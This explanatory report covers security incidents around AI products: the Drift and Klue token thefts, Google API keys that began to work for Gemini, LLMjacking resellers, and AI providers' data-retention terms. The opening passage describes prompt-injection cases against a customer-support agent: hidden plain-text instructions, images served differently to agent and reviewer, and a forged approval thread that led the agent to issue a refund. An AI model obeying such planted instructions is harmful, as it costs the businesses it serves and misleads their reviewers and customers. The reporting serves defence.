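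But De Ceukelaire also found ways to deceive the reviewer. An email can contain a formatted version and a plain one with different text. The employee sees an ordinary password reset request in the formatted version, while the agent reads an instruction in the plain one. An image can work the same way if the attacker's server sends the employee a green tick and the agent a picture containing instructions.

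In another example, the attacker typed a fake earlier email exchange in which the support department approved a $4,200 refund. The support software displayed the fake reply as a real message from a colleague, and the agent treated it as approval. This resembles the forged chat histories in the website plugins, except that here the forgery could also fool an employee. The agent's sources can mislead a reviewer too. A comment in a company's forum advertised a discount code that didn't exist, and the agent later cited the comment to a customer. On the employee's screen, the citation looked like any other internal document.

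Ayoub and De Ceukelaire conclude that human oversight doesn't inherently make these systems safer. Their examples support this for reviewers who see only the customer's email or the agent's account of it. Reviewers would be better protected if the software showed them the action itself, such as the refund amount, the email's recipient and the number of records attached, and checked the company's own records for any earlier approval.

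Human support workers can be talked into handing over accounts just as chatbots can, Ian Goldin, a researcher at the network company Lumen, told KrebsOnSecurity. Requiring staff to approve every change of address could also bring back long waits. Before Meta introduced its assistant, recovering a locked Instagram account could take weeks, according to a security blog that KrebsOnSecurity quotes. A shop could instead let its code handle customers who can log in, and reserve its staff for those who have lost both their password and access to their old mailbox.

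## The Drift breach: access tokens stolen from a chatbot vendor

In August 2025, attackers copied customer records from companies that used a sales chatbot called Drift. They had broken into the systems of Drift's owner, the Atlanta software company Salesloft, and stolen the OAuth tokens that connected the chatbot to its customers' other software. They did not have to persuade the chatbot of anything, unlike the people who hijacked Instagram accounts in 2026 by asking Meta's assistant for help.

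### Why a sales chatbot holds tokens

Drift is a chat widget for company websites (The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, *At least 700 organizations potentially impacted by hack of Atlanta tech firm*, 2025). Companies use it to turn website visitors into buyers, so it records promising visitors as sales leads in Salesforce. It can also connect to the company's email and Slack.

Visitors use the chatbot at night and at weekends, when no employee is there to log in for it. An administrator therefore logs in to Salesforce once, with a password and usually a second factor, and approves the connection. Salesforce then gives Drift an access token, which Drift sends with each request, and a refresh token, which it uses to get a new access token when the old one expires. Until someone revokes the approval, anyone who copies a working token can make the same requests as Drift, without the password or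 the second factor.

Those requests can go well beyond the chatbot's job. The internet security company Cloudflare used Drift to let website visitors contact it, but anyone with the connection's credential could read the text of Cloudflare's support cases.

Salesloft says it has more than 5,000 customers (Krebs on Security, 2025). Drift could connect to 58 outside tools, according to a vendor guide cited in CyberScoop's *Salesloft Drift compromised en masse, impacting all third-party integrations*. An attacker who reached Drift's token store could enter many companies' systems without attacking each company separately.

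### From a GitHub account to the tokens

Salesloft hired Mandiant, Google's incident response firm, to investigate, and published the findings in its *Trust Center*. Mandiant dated the start of the intrusion to 22 March 2025. Between March and June, the attackers used Salesloft's GitHub account to download source code, add a guest user and set up workflows, which are scripts that GitHub runs automatically. They also used GitHub access tokens to look for secrets, and copied some from the settings of Salesloft's software.

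The attackers then entered the part of Amazon's cloud, Amazon Web Services (AWS), where Drift ran, and obtained the tokens for its customers' connections. The secrets from GitHub may have let them in, but Salesloft doesn't say so in its summaries. Salesloft also did not explain how the attackers got into its GitHub account, as CyberScoop noted when the first findings came out. According to CyberScoop's *Hundreds of Salesforce customers impacted by attack spree*, Google analyst Tyler McLellan said that one token stolen from Salesloft was enough to reach the tokens of any organisation linked to Drift.

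### Exports from 8 to 18 August

Google described the theft in an advisory on 26 August, *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025). According to the advisory, the attackers used the tokens on Salesforce from as early as 8 August until at least 18 August. The attackers counted each company's accounts, sales opportunities, users and support cases, and exported large numbers of records. They automated this work with a Python program.

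The attackers then searched the exported records for passwords, AWS access keys and Snowflake tokens, which could give them access to other systems. Snowflake is a service where companies store and analyse data. Searching for AWS keys can be simple because the identifiers of long-term keys all begin with the same four letters. The attackers later deleted their query jobs from Salesforce, but the logs remained.

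On 9 August they also used tokens from Drift's email feature to read mail in what Google called a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. They could open only the individual accounts that someone had connected to Drift. Google confirmed this on 28 August. Two days earlier, it had repeated in its advisory Salesloft's assurance that customers without the Salesforce connection were safe.

Krebs on Security reports that the stolen tokens also included some for Slack, Microsoft's Azure cloud and OpenAI. Charles Carmakal, Mandiant's chief technology officer, told CyberScoop that his team had evidence of other affected platforms but didn't name them. The attackers could probably have read some companies' Slack messages, but neither Google's advisory nor Salesloft's notices report that they did.

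On 20 August Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's Salesforce tokens, and according to Google the attacks stopped. In its notice that day, Salesloft mentioned only "a security issue" and asked administrators to reconnect Drift to Salesforce. Mandiant later dated the end of the intrusion to 5 September, the day Salesloft took Drift offline. Administrators who reconnected before then may therefore have given new tokens to a system that was still compromised.

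Google eventually told customers to treat every credential stored in or connected to Drift as compromised. Salesloft could cancel the OAuth tokens for everyone at once, but it could not cancel the API keys that some customers had used to connect other services. Those customers had to revoke each key at the service that issued it.

Google said it knew of more than 700 "potentially impacted" organisations, meaning it considered them exposed but had not confirmed a theft from each one. By early September, 22 companies had confirmed they were affected, according to The Hacker News (2025). The actual number of thefts is probably between these figures, since many companies don't announce a breach unless they have to. Salesforce spoke of a "small number of customers", which is hard to reconcile with Google's estimate unless most of the 700 lost nothing.

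The estimate may also understate exposure, because Google did not raise it after learning that the theft extended beyond Salesforce. One apparent victim may have been a former Drift customer whose token still worked after the company stopped using the chatbot.

### What the attackers took from Cloudflare

Cloudflare (2025) published a to-the-second timeline of the theft. The first sign came on 9 August, when the attackers tested a Cloudflare API token with TruffleHog, a free tool that finds secrets in text and checks whether they work. The token was invalid. Cloudflare doesn't know where it came from, but it may have been in another Drift customer's records. If so, the attackers were trying out stolen credentials within a day or so of the first exports.

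The attackers entered Cloudflare's Salesforce system on the evening of 12 August. Over the next two days they studied how the company organised its support cases and looked up Salesforce's request limits. Cloudflare thinks they wanted to stay under those limits to avoid detection. On 17 August they switched to a different server and exported the text of the support cases in just over three minutes. They deleted the export job 24 seconds later, but Cloudflare reconstructed it from the remaining logs.

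The export contained each case's subject line, correspondence, and the customer's contact details, such as company name, email address, phone number and country. It included no attachments. Cloudflare says the exposure was limited to support cases, although its timeline also lists a query for the names, email addresses and phone numbers of up to 20 Salesforce users.

The correspondence was the most dangerous part. Cloudflare doesn't ask customers to send passwords or keys, but a customer whose website is down may paste in a log or a key to help support find the fault. Any secret they paste stays in the case after the problem is solved, and anyone who can read the case can use it. Cloudflare searched the stolen text and found 104 of its own API tokens. It replaced them all and found no suspicious activity involving them.

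Cloudflare designed its search to find its own secrets, but customers may also have pasted credentials for other companies' services into support cases. It therefore told them to consider anything they had shared there compromised.

Salesforce and Salesloft notified Cloudflare on 23 August, six days after the export. Cloudflare then disabled Drift, removed all of Salesloft's software, and disconnected every other outside service from its Salesforce system. It reconnected the other services with new credentials and introduced a process for replacing the credentials every week. Weekly replacement limits how long a stolen credential works, but the attackers took less than five days to get from their first login to the export.

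Cloudflare also recommends accepting a vendor's credentials only from known internet addresses. Drift's traffic was supposed to come from a published list of addresses, but the attackers used rented servers and Tor, a network that hides a user's location. Accepting only the listed addresses would have blocked those requests. However, the attackers had already entered Drift's own cloud, and the restriction might not have stopped requests sent through it.

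The tax software company Avalara also used Drift for the chat on its website. Avalara said in *Updated information regarding a security update for Salesloft Drift* that it had so far found no customer credentials in its support cases. But Salesforce had told Avalara that its logs couldn't recreate the exact search results the attackers saw, so a victim may know what the attackers searched for but not everything they found.

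AppFolio, which makes software for property managers, lost the names and Social Security numbers of 72,444 people, according to ClaimDepot. These people had dealt with AppFolio's customers in the real estate industry, so many had probably never heard of Drift or used a chatbot that ran on it.

Companies can reduce this kind of loss before a breach. McDermott's *Salesloft Drift supply chain attack leads to widespread data theft* notes that several victims reported passwords, API keys and system configurations in their support records. Many keys have a recognisable format, which is how the attackers found them. A support form could detect keys by the same formats and remove them before saving the message.

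### Whether this was an AI security failure

Mandiant and Google describe no step in which the attackers tricked a model. The attackers would have found the same tokens if Drift had sent only prewritten replies, and a filter against prompt injection would have made no difference. Cory Michal, AppOmni's security chief, told CyberScoop that the abuse of OAuth tokens and connections between cloud services had long been a known blind spot. Security Boulevard's *Salesforce Faces Lawsuits Over Compromises of Third-Party Apps* (2025) quotes researchers at Grip Security, who wrote that the attackers had exploited the permissions between applications instead of deceiving users.

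The Drift breach therefore reveals little about whether language models are safe, and a security review that tested only the chatbot's answers would have missed the danger. But a company that installs a chatbot also has to trust the vendor with its credentials. AI products give companies new reasons to connect their customer records to outside vendors, because a chatbot that can look up a customer, notify a salesperson and write an email is more useful than one that can only talk, and each of these abilities needs a credential.

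The review would also have to continue after installation. Requests made with a stolen token come from an integration the company has approved, so they look like normal automation and don't set off sign-in alarms, as The Hacker News' *Microsoft Maps Three Salesforce Attack Paths* (2026) explains. At Cloudflare, the unusual signs were a new server address and the export of the support cases in one job. A monitoring system could have flagged either one without examining any chatbot conversations.

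### Extortion, lawsuits and the end of Drift

Investigators have not determined who carried out the theft. Google calls the attackers UNC6395 and Cloudflare calls them GRUB1, but these are only labels for a pattern of activity. In late August 2025, members of a new Telegram channel that used the names of several known hacking groups, including ShinyHunters, repeatedly claimed responsibility. They offered no proof, and Austin Larsen of Google told Krebs on Security that they seemed to know only what the press had reported.

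A separate campaign against Salesforce customers added to the confusion. Callers posing as IT support persuaded employees to approve a malicious app disguised as Salesforce's Data Loader. The callers claimed to be ShinyHunters and targeted companies including Adidas, Qantas and the insurer Allianz Life. Like the Drift attackers, they gained access to Salesforce data through OAuth, but they had to deceive an employee at each company.

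Later reports strengthened the link between ShinyHunters and the Drift data. Bloomberg's *Salesforce Tells Clients It Won’t Pay Hackers for Extortion* (2025) reports that in October 2025 Salesforce told customers it would not pay a ransom and had credible intelligence that ShinyHunters planned to release data from the Drift incident. In January 2026 the food delivery company Grubhub confirmed a breach and extortion demands. IT Brew's *Forgot about Salesforce data theft?* (2026) cites reporting that the extortionists had used data from the Drift theft and that sources identified them as ShinyHunters. Michal thought the groups might overlap. But extortionists can buy stolen data, so having it doesn't prove they took it.

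Grubhub's case also shows why revoking Drift's tokens did not end the danger. In August 2025 Mandiant had seen no further use of the stolen credentials in its investigations. Michal told IT Brew that the attackers appeared to have stolen other secrets from the Salesforce records, and that those secrets still work until each customer replaces them. He expected more extortion attempts.

The lawsuit most directly about Drift is a proposed class action against Salesloft and AppFolio in a federal court in Georgia (Caulder, *Salesloft, AppFolio Face Class Action Over Data Breach*, October 2025). The plaintiffs allege that the breach exposed the personal information of more than 72,000 people.

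Most of the better-known suits concern the phone calls. In December 2025 a panel of federal judges refused to combine 41 cases from several states. The judges wrote in the Judicial Panel on Multidistrict Litigation's *Transfer Order and Order Denying Transfer* (2025) that each breach involved a social engineering attack on a Salesforce customer, and that the facts would differ between companies. In January 2026 a judge in California consolidated 13 suits there, according to the Daily Journal's *Judge consolidates Salesforce data breach class actions in Northern California* (2026).

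In September 2026, a federal judge in California largely denied Salesforce's request to dismiss a proposed class action (Rothauser, 2026, *Salesforce Must Face Claims Over Customer Data Breach*). The case covers data from Allianz, Farmers and TransUnion, so it does not decide who is liable for the Drift theft. But it could matter to victims of that theft, because the plaintiffs argue that weaknesses in Salesforce's platform let the hackers in.

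Salesforce removed Drift from its app store in August 2025 and then cut its connections to Salesforce and Slack. The chatbot disappeared from customers' websites while Drift was offline from 5 to 16 September. Forrester's *The Implications Of Salesloft’s Drift Data Breach* called the incident a business crisis as well as a security failure because it came two weeks after the merger announcement. By February 2026, Salesforce had restored its connections to Salesloft's other products but not to any Drift app.

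In March 2026 Clari + Salesloft announced that it would phase out Drift and refer customers to 1mind, which makes AI sales agents. It described the change as a move to more advanced technology. The breach may have contributed to the decision, because a sales chatbot is much less useful if it can't write to Salesforce. Customers who switch will have to connect their systems to another vendor, and they should revoke Drift's remaining credentials when they do.

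### The same method at Klue

In June 2026 attackers stole tokens from Klue, a Canadian company whose software gathers information about its customers' competitors and sales. Help Net Security's *Klue breach lead to Salesforce data theft, Huntress affected* (2026) reports that they got in on 11 June with an old API credential. Klue had created the credential to connect to another company's product but abandoned the project at the prototype stage. The attackers then added code to Klue's software that collected the OAuth tokens customers used for Salesforce, Slack, Google Drive and other services.

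Klue noticed the intrusion on 12 June, according to *Klue Confirms Breach Exposed CRM Data Across Integrations* (Millward, 2026). The company removed the code and sent a general alert the next day, without saying which customers had lost data. Staff at one affected customer, the security company Huntress, found out on 16 June from an email that gave them 48 hours to respond. Huntress says the attackers took business contacts, price quotes and sales messages, but no passwords or payment card details. It attributes the theft to an extortion group called Icarus, because the email and the group's website gave the same contact ID on a messaging service.

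Klue sells market intelligence, and the theft did not involve a website chatbot. The victims included the security company Tanium, which The Hacker News also lists among the organisations exposed through Drift. Removing Drift as soon as it learned of the first breach would not have protected Tanium from the second, because Klue held its own tokens. The attackers used a credential that Klue no longer needed but had never revoked. Salesforce disabled the Klue app's connection six days later, on 17 June.

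## Google API keys that came to open Gemini

In February 2026 the security company Truffle Security reported that nearly 3,000 Google API keys on public web pages worked as credentials for Gemini models. Anyone could copy these keys, whereas the attackers in the Drift and Klue thefts had to break into a vendor's systems to get tokens. Website owners had published the keys on Google's instructions, in some cases before the Gemini API existed.

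### Why an app can't hide a key

A program sends its API key with every request. Google then looks up the key's project, the unit a customer uses to group services and pay for them. If the requested service is switched on for that project and the key is allowed to use it, Google carries out the request and bills the project. Google notes that its standard keys don't identify the caller. Anyone with a copy of a key can make the same requests at the owner's expense.

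A browser downloads a page's code to run it, so any visitor can read a key stored in that code. Anyone who downloads a phone app can likewise read the keys in its code. Oversecured's *That AI You Confide in May Be an Open Book* (2026) describes a companion chatbot app whose code contained its developer's OpenAI token and a private key for Google Cloud.

The usual remedy is to keep the key on the developer's own server. That server then has to check who is sending requests and limit how often they can do so, or strangers can use the model through it without seeing the key. Attackers look for servers that lack these protections. Pillar Security's *Operation Bizarre Bazaar* reports 35,000 attack sessions against exposed AI systems, and Techzine's *First large-scale LLMjacking generates tens of thousands of attacks* lists chatbot servers without a login or a request limit among the usual targets.

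### How a map key became a Gemini key

A Google Maps key has to be in the web page because the visitor's browser fetches the map directly from Google. Leon recounts in *Google API Keys Weren't Secrets. But then Gemini Changed the Rules* that Google told developers for more than a decade that such keys were not secrets. They identified the project for billing and gave no access to private data.

Google then used the same type of key for Gemini. By default, a new key worked with every service in its project, including services the owner switched on later. In Leon's example, a company put a Maps key on its website three years ago, and last month one of its developers enabled Gemini in the same project for an internal prototype. The key on the website then worked for Gemini too, and Google warned nobody.

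Truffle Security searched the November 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a web archive, and found 2,863 live keys that could access Gemini. The owners included major financial institutions, security companies and Google itself. One Google key had been on a product's public website since at least February 2023. Common Crawl doesn't contain every page on the web, so the real number was probably higher.

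Truffle Security reported the problem to Google on 21 November 2025. Four days later Google replied that this was intended behaviour, much as Slack and ServiceNow had first responded to researchers who reported flaws to them. After Truffle Security sent examples from Google's own websites, Google reclassified the report as a bug on 2 December and asked for the full list of keys. By 12 December it had begun to block exposed keys from accessing Gemini. The underlying design had not changed when the 90-day disclosure period ended on 19 February 2026. Google told The Hacker News that it had measures to detect and block leaked keys (*Thousands of Public Google Cloud API Keys Exposed with Gemini Access*, 2026).

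Google introduced the broader fix in stages. On 7 May 2026, it blocked unrestricted keys that had long been unused. On 19 June, it stopped accepting any unrestricted key for Gemini, which cut off the typical old Maps key. It planned to reject all standard keys from September and replace them with "auth keys", which belong to a service account and work only with Gemini by default. According to Truffle Security's *Google Fixes the Gemini API Key Privilege Escalation Issue* (2026), this solves the core problem because enabling Gemini can no longer turn a Maps key into a Gemini credential. But between February and June, anyone who had read the research could look for keys that Google hadn't yet blocked.

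### Keys in phone apps

Two companies have since looked for Google keys in Android apps, with very different results. Quokka's *Hundreds of Thousands of Mobile Apps May Now Be Exposing AI Access* reports that 39.5 percent of 250,000 apps, or nearly 100,000, contained one. These apps contained about 35,000 different keys, so many apps must share a key. The figures don't measure how many of the keys open Gemini.

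CloudSEK's *Hardcoded Google API Keys in Top Android Apps Now Expose Gemini AI* did test whether keys opened Gemini. It found 32 that did, in 22 of the 10,000 most installed apps, including the shopping app Taobao and Google Pay for Business. That is about one popular app in 450, far fewer than Quokka's title suggests. Many projects had probably never enabled Gemini, and Google had already begun blocking leaked keys. CloudSEK puts the 22 apps' combined installations at more than 500 million, but that is not the number of people whose data was at risk.

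### Reading what the owner uploaded

Someone with a working key could request a list of the files the project's owner had uploaded to Gemini, as well as the project's cached content, which is material stored for reuse across requests. For a chatbot, this could include internal documents or files from customers. The key alone doesn't open the app's database, which has separate access rules.

CloudSEK found such files in one of the 22 apps, the English course ELSA Speak. Its researchers used the app's key to get a multi-page list of audio files, probably recordings that learners had submitted to have their pronunciation checked. They say they made the request only to confirm access, and they report no theft. The other 31 keys led to empty file stores, although a developer could have uploaded something later.

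Leon doesn't say how many of the website keys gave access to files. If they were like the keys in the apps, most exposed no documents on the day of the test, but all of them could be used to spend the owner's money.

### Running up the owner's bill

Since 1 December 2026, Google Cloud has charged $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens for Gemini 4 Carbon, one of its most capable models. If a thief sends requests of 10,000 tokens (roughly 7,500 words) and receives answers of 1,000 tokens, each request costs 6 cents, 4 for the input and 2 for the output. At ten requests a second, the bill grows by $36 a minute, $2,160 an hour and about $52,000 a day.

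Ten requests a second is a low rate for this kind of crime. Business Standard's *LLMJacking* describes a May 2026 case, investigated by the security company CrowdStrike, in which an attacker sent nearly 200,000 requests in two minutes before the provider slowed the traffic. The thief also chooses which model to use, so the key's owner can't rely on a cheaper one to reduce the bill.

The best-known victim is a three-person software company in Mexico. Tom's Hardware's *Gemini API key thief racks up $82,314 in charges* reports that the company normally spent $180 a month and was charged $82,314.44 for 48 hours in February 2026. That is about $1,700 an hour, enough for eight of the six-cent requests every second. The thief used an older model and also generated images, so the actual traffic would have been different. A Google representative first answered that customers share responsibility for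 security, which suggested the company would have to pay.

Nobody has established how the thief got that key. In another case CloudSEK describes, which is closer to Leon's example, a developer with an educational app enabled Gemini in a project that had old, unrestricted keys. When he got an alert for $40 in charges, he revoked all his keys within ten minutes. But Google's billing display was about 30 hours behind, and the next day it showed $15,400. A small Japanese company was charged about $128,000 even though its code was private and it used Gemini only for internal tools, so not every stolen key comes from a public page.

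These are the victims' own accounts, mostly from online forums. Tests by the security company Aikido support one of their claims, that charges can continue after the owner reacts. Enterprise DNA's *Google API keys active 23 minutes after deletion* (2026) reports that Aikido deleted keys in ten trials and Google still accepted them for up to 23 minutes. At $36 a minute, 23 minutes would cost another $828.

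### The trade in stolen access

A thief who has no use for so many answers can sell them to other people. Security researchers call the theft of access to language models LLMjacking. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026), published in November with Mandiant, draws on break-ins that Mandiant investigated at banks, retailers, and technology and transport companies. Some of these companies were charged more than $100,000 in one day, according to Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills of up to $1 million* (2026).

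Some groups break into companies, while others run what Google calls LLM Mixers, services that pool stolen access and sell it to subscribers. One of them, Jet Night, charges about $60 a month for unlimited use of leading models, while a comparable legitimate subscription costs $100 to $250. Google thinks Jet Night can profit at that price only by using stolen keys. One of Jet Night's suppliers made more than 500,000 calls on a victim's account in under eight hours, costing nearly $1 million.

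That is about 17 calls a second at almost $2 each, which is 30 times the price of each request in the example above. At Gemini 4 Carbon's prices, $2 would pay for 300,000 tokens of input and 40,000 of output. The subscribers may have been running programming agents, which often send a lot of code and conversation with each request, or they may have used more expensive models.

Besides keys copied from public pages, attackers use stolen cloud credentials, such as service account keys or GitHub tokens, which Google and Mandiant found were the most common way in. In several cases the victim had not been using the cloud provider's AI services, and the attackers switched them on. A company can therefore receive a large bill for models it never meant to use. Google's new keys won't prevent this if the intruder has an administrator's permissions.

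Unit 42, the research and incident response team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, also describes these businesses, which it calls "transfer stations". Many advertise on Chinese-language marketplaces such as Taobao and use free software to distribute customers' requests among the available keys. Many customers are developers who want cheap access or live where the provider doesn't offer its models. Customers are also at risk, because the operator can read their prompts, search them for sensitive data, and secretly substitute a weaker model.

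Resellers used to be more careful with their victims' accounts. Dark Reading's *LLM Hijackers Quickly Incorporate DeepSeek API Keys* reported in February 2025 that resellers spread requests over dozens or hundreds of accounts so that no single bill would attract attention. One service had 55 keys for the Chinese company DeepSeek alone. The Jet Night supplier ran up a very large bill in one working day. Jet Night has since announced several outages, probably because victims revoked their keys.

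Prices suggest that demand is growing. According to an earlier Google report cited in ITmedia's *LLM乗っ取りでサイバー攻撃者がコスト節約 知財流出の危険性も高まる「LLMジャッキング」の深刻度* (2026), the average price of an AI account on criminal forums more than doubled in 2026. Nobody has a reliable figure for the total losses. Kirk's *Inside the underground market for AI access* (2026), Google and Unit 42 all mention a bill of nearly $1 million, and some of them may be describing the same victim.

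### Caps, restrictions and credentials that expire

Several of the victims had no automatic limit on spending. The developer with the $15,400 bill had set up a budget alert, but budget alerts only send a message. Google has since added monthly caps that stop requests. Developers can set a cap for each project, and Google also imposes one on the whole billing account. The account cap starts at $250 and rises to $2,000 and then to $20,000 or more as the customer pays its bills.

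At $36 a minute, a thief would reach the $250 cap in seven minutes and the $20,000 cap in a little over nine hours. Google raises the account cap automatically once a customer has paid a total of $1,000 and 30 days have passed since the first payment. A company that spends $180 a month, like the one in Mexico, would qualify after six months and then have a cap more than a hundred times its normal bill. To keep a lower limit, the company would have to set a project cap itself.

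PPC Land's *Google finally adds Gemini API spend caps after billing chaos hit devs* reports that a cap takes about ten minutes to work and that the customer owes whatever the thief spends in that time. In the Jet Night theft, ten minutes cost about $20,000. Google also limits how much some accounts can spend in any ten minutes, which could reduce the loss. A cap that stops the thief also stops the owner's chatbot. Caps don't protect uploaded files, and according to Unit 42, attackers who control an administrator's account can remove the caps.

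A key's owner can restrict which services it opens. If the owners of the old map keys had restricted them to Maps, the keys would not have opened Gemini when it was enabled. This doesn't help with a leaked key that is meant for Gemini, but the owner can also restrict where requests come from. If the key is on a server, the owner can allow requests only from that server's internet address, so a copy of the key won't work elsewhere. If the key is in a web page, the owner can allow only requests that give the right website as their source, but Leon notes that callers can get around this check.

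Unit 42 also recommends replacing long-term keys with tokens that soon expire. If a developer accidentally published one, it would usually be useless by the time someone found it months later. Such tokens would offer less protection against organised resellers, who in Unit 42's cases used stolen credentials within minutes. At the example's rate, a token that lasts an hour could still cost its owner $2,160. An attacker may also be able to get new tokens, as the Drift attackers could with refresh tokens. In the CrowdStrike case, the attacker started with a long-term key that couldn't open the AI models, used it to get temporary credentials, and then gave themselves the missing permissions.

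## What API providers and resellers store: OpenAI and 302.ai

CloudSEK's researchers could list an English course's audio files because the developer had uploaded them to Gemini and Google was still storing them. How much a provider stores depends on its terms and on the features the developer uses. A company that buys access to a model through a reseller also leaves a copy of its data with the reseller, under different terms.

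### From request to deletion

An API request to OpenAI can leave data in a cache, an abuse-monitoring log and the developer's storage area on OpenAI's servers. The cache saves work when many requests begin with the same long instructions. OpenAI may keep the model's encrypted intermediate calculations for that text on the machine that made them for up to 24 hours. The abuse-monitoring log can contain the prompt, the answer and the results of automated checks for misuse. OpenAI may keep this log longer than the usual 30 days if the law requires it or to protect its services or other people from harm.

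The data kept in the storage area depends on how the developer built the chatbot. OpenAI's Chat Completions interface normally leaves nothing there, while Conversations stores the whole chat, and the customer can't tell which one the chatbot uses.

Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?* says the company deletes API prompts and answers within 30 days by default, but its developer guide, *API and data retention*, says the company keeps none by default except with its most capable models. A customer should probably plan for 30 days.

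For the Gemini API, Google's *Abuse monitoring* sets a longer period of 55 days for prompts, answers and any added context. Google employees may read what the filters flag. Since 26 October 2026, many new projects also keep a second log, which belongs to the developer. According to Google's *Data logging and sharing*, this log is separate from the abuse log and on by default, but the developer can turn it off. Its entries also expire after 55 days by default.

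None of the three companies trains its models on paying API customers' data without permission. OpenAI has followed this rule since March 2023. For free use, Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2024) let the company use prompts and answers to improve its products, and human reviewers may read them after Google has disconnected them from the account. Google tells developers not to submit confidential or personal information on the free quota, but a developer who tests a support chatbot there with real customer messages would be submitting such information. In the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom, Google applies its stricter paid terms to free use as well.

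Consumer apps keep chats longer because people want to return to them. OpenAI normally keeps a ChatGPT conversation until the user deletes it, then removes it from its systems within 30 days, according to *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025). Claude works the same way, but according to Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, the company can keep a de-identified copy for up to five years if the user allows training. Deleting a chat keeps it out of future training but can't remove it from a model already trained on it.

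Google's Gemini app deletes chats after 18 months by default, according to Terms.Law, a website about companies' terms. If a human reviewer has read a chat, Google may keep it for up to three years, even if the user deletes it. Google last updated its notice for the app on 26 October 2026, so users should check these periods in that notice.

| Service | Normal storage | Training | What Google, OpenAI or Anthropic may keep longer | Date of terms |
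|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, API | Abuse log up to 30 days; stored responses at least 30 days; conversations and files until deleted | Only if the customer opts in | Data needed for legal reasons or to prevent harm | November 2026 |
| Anthropic, API | Up to 30 days; files until deleted or expired | Only with permission | Flagged chats up to 2 years and their safety scores up to 7; feedback 5 years | December 2026 for the developer guide; the rest undated |
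| Google, paid Gemini API | Abuse log 55 days; developer's log 55 days | Only logs the developer shares | Logs the developer shares | April 2025 for training; October 2026 for the developer's log |
| Google, unpaid Gemini API | Abuse log 55 days | Yes, outside the EEA, Switzerland and the UK | Data used to improve products | May 2024 |
| OpenAI, ChatGPT Free, Plus and Pro | Until deleted, then up to 30 days | The user decides in the settings | Data needed for legal or security reasons | June 2025 |
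| Anthropic, Claude Free, Pro and Max | Until deleted, then up to 30 days | The user decides in the settings | Training copies up to 5 years; flagged chats up to 2 | Undated |
| Google, Gemini app | 18 months; 72 hours if the user turns activity saving off | Reviewers read some chats to improve Gemini | Reviewed chats up to 3 years | March 2025; 18-month default undated |

### What "zero data retention" leaves out

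Business customers can ask OpenAI or Anthropic for zero data retention, which means the provider doesn't store prompts or answers after responding. The provider has to approve each customer, and despite its name, the arrangement doesn't cover everything.

The agreement doesn't cover features that can't work without storage. Uploaded files, for example, stay on OpenAI's or Anthropic's servers despite the agreement. Anthropic keeps batch jobs, which process many requests at once, for 29 days, and data from its code-running tool for up to 30. Anthropic warns developers not to rely on the API to block such features. A programmer can therefore add file uploads to a chatbot and get no error message showing that the agreement doesn't cover those files.

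Both companies also make exceptions for safety. OpenAI scans uploaded images and keeps any that may show child sexual abuse for a person to check. Anthropic may keep a flagged conversation for up to two years. Under the arrangement, Anthropic also keeps the results of its safety classifiers, the programs that flag conversations.

The agreement also doesn't bind the outside websites and tools that the model uses. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention* describes a similar gap within one provider. When Gemini looks something up with Google Search, Google stores queries derived from the prompt for up to three days, and customers who use this feature can't turn that storage off.

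In June 2026 Anthropic stopped offering zero retention for its most capable models. Its *Data retention practices for Covered Models* (2026) requires 30 days of storage for Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5 and later models of similar ability. Anthropic argues that some attacks are visible only across many requests, since an attacker may send hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden prompt until one works, or spread an espionage campaign over many sessions. By default, Anthropic's employees can't read the stored text, and the company records every exception in a log that reviewers can't alter.

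OpenAI agreed about the danger but announced a different remedy in August. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) describes a system that looks for misuse across related conversations and sends OpenAI only a narrow warning signal, without the text of the conversations. Anthropic had acknowledged that its rule requiring data logs would be unpopular and that it could lose business, especially if competitors didn't follow.

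A few weeks later Anthropic announced something similar. According to its *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, customers can keep the monitored data in their own cloud accounts, under their own encryption keys. Anthropic's software checks the data and sends any warnings to the customer's staff. Until this is ready, some customers can use the Fable models with ordinary zero retention, but Anthropic's *Covered Models* limits the offer to their internal business applications, so a public website chatbot would apparently not qualify.

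With both new systems, the provider doesn't need to keep a copy of conversations because the customer keeps one. This suits a bank that already protects such records, but it gives a small company another store of conversations to protect, and a thief or a court could still obtain them from the company.

### When a court overrides deletion

All these providers make an exception for data they have to keep by law. For more than four months in 2025, that exception applied to most ChatGPT users and many companies using OpenAI's API.

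The New York Times and other publishers are suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, and they wanted ChatGPT's answers as evidence. OpenAI was deleting some of those answers, partly because users asked it to. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang (2025) recounts in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation* that in January she refused to order "wholesale preservation" and asked whether OpenAI could separate or anonymise the chats that users wanted deleted. OpenAI objected to keeping everything, citing its users' wishes and privacy laws around the world.

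By May OpenAI still hadn't told the court whether it would save the data voluntarily, and the publishers had suggested in a letter that the volume of deleted conversations was significant. On 13 May 2025 Wang ordered OpenAI to "preserve and segregate all output log data" that it would otherwise delete from then on. The order applied even if a user had requested the deletion or a privacy law required it.

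According to OpenAI, the order covered ChatGPT Free, Plus, Pro and Team, and API customers without a zero-retention agreement. It didn't cover ChatGPT Enterprise or ChatGPT Edu. It also didn't cover requests under zero-retention agreements, because OpenAI had no stored copies to preserve.

OpenAI's chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, called the publishers' demand sweeping and unnecessary. The company argued that the publishers were only speculating that deleted chats would help their case, and that storing chats indefinitely broke its promises to users. The publishers worried that evidence was disappearing while the case went on, and District Judge Sidney Stein sided with them on 26 June. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025) reports that he found it a "permissible inference" that some users would want to delete their chats because they might be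 using ChatGPT to infringe copyright. The inference is reasonable if it applies to even a small share of users, but the order also covered everyone else's deleted chats.

It also affected companies that had nothing to do with the case. Suppose a shop ran a chatbot on OpenAI's API on ordinary terms and had told its customers that OpenAI would delete their messages after 30 days. From May this was no longer true, and the shop couldn't do anything about messages it had already sent to OpenAI.

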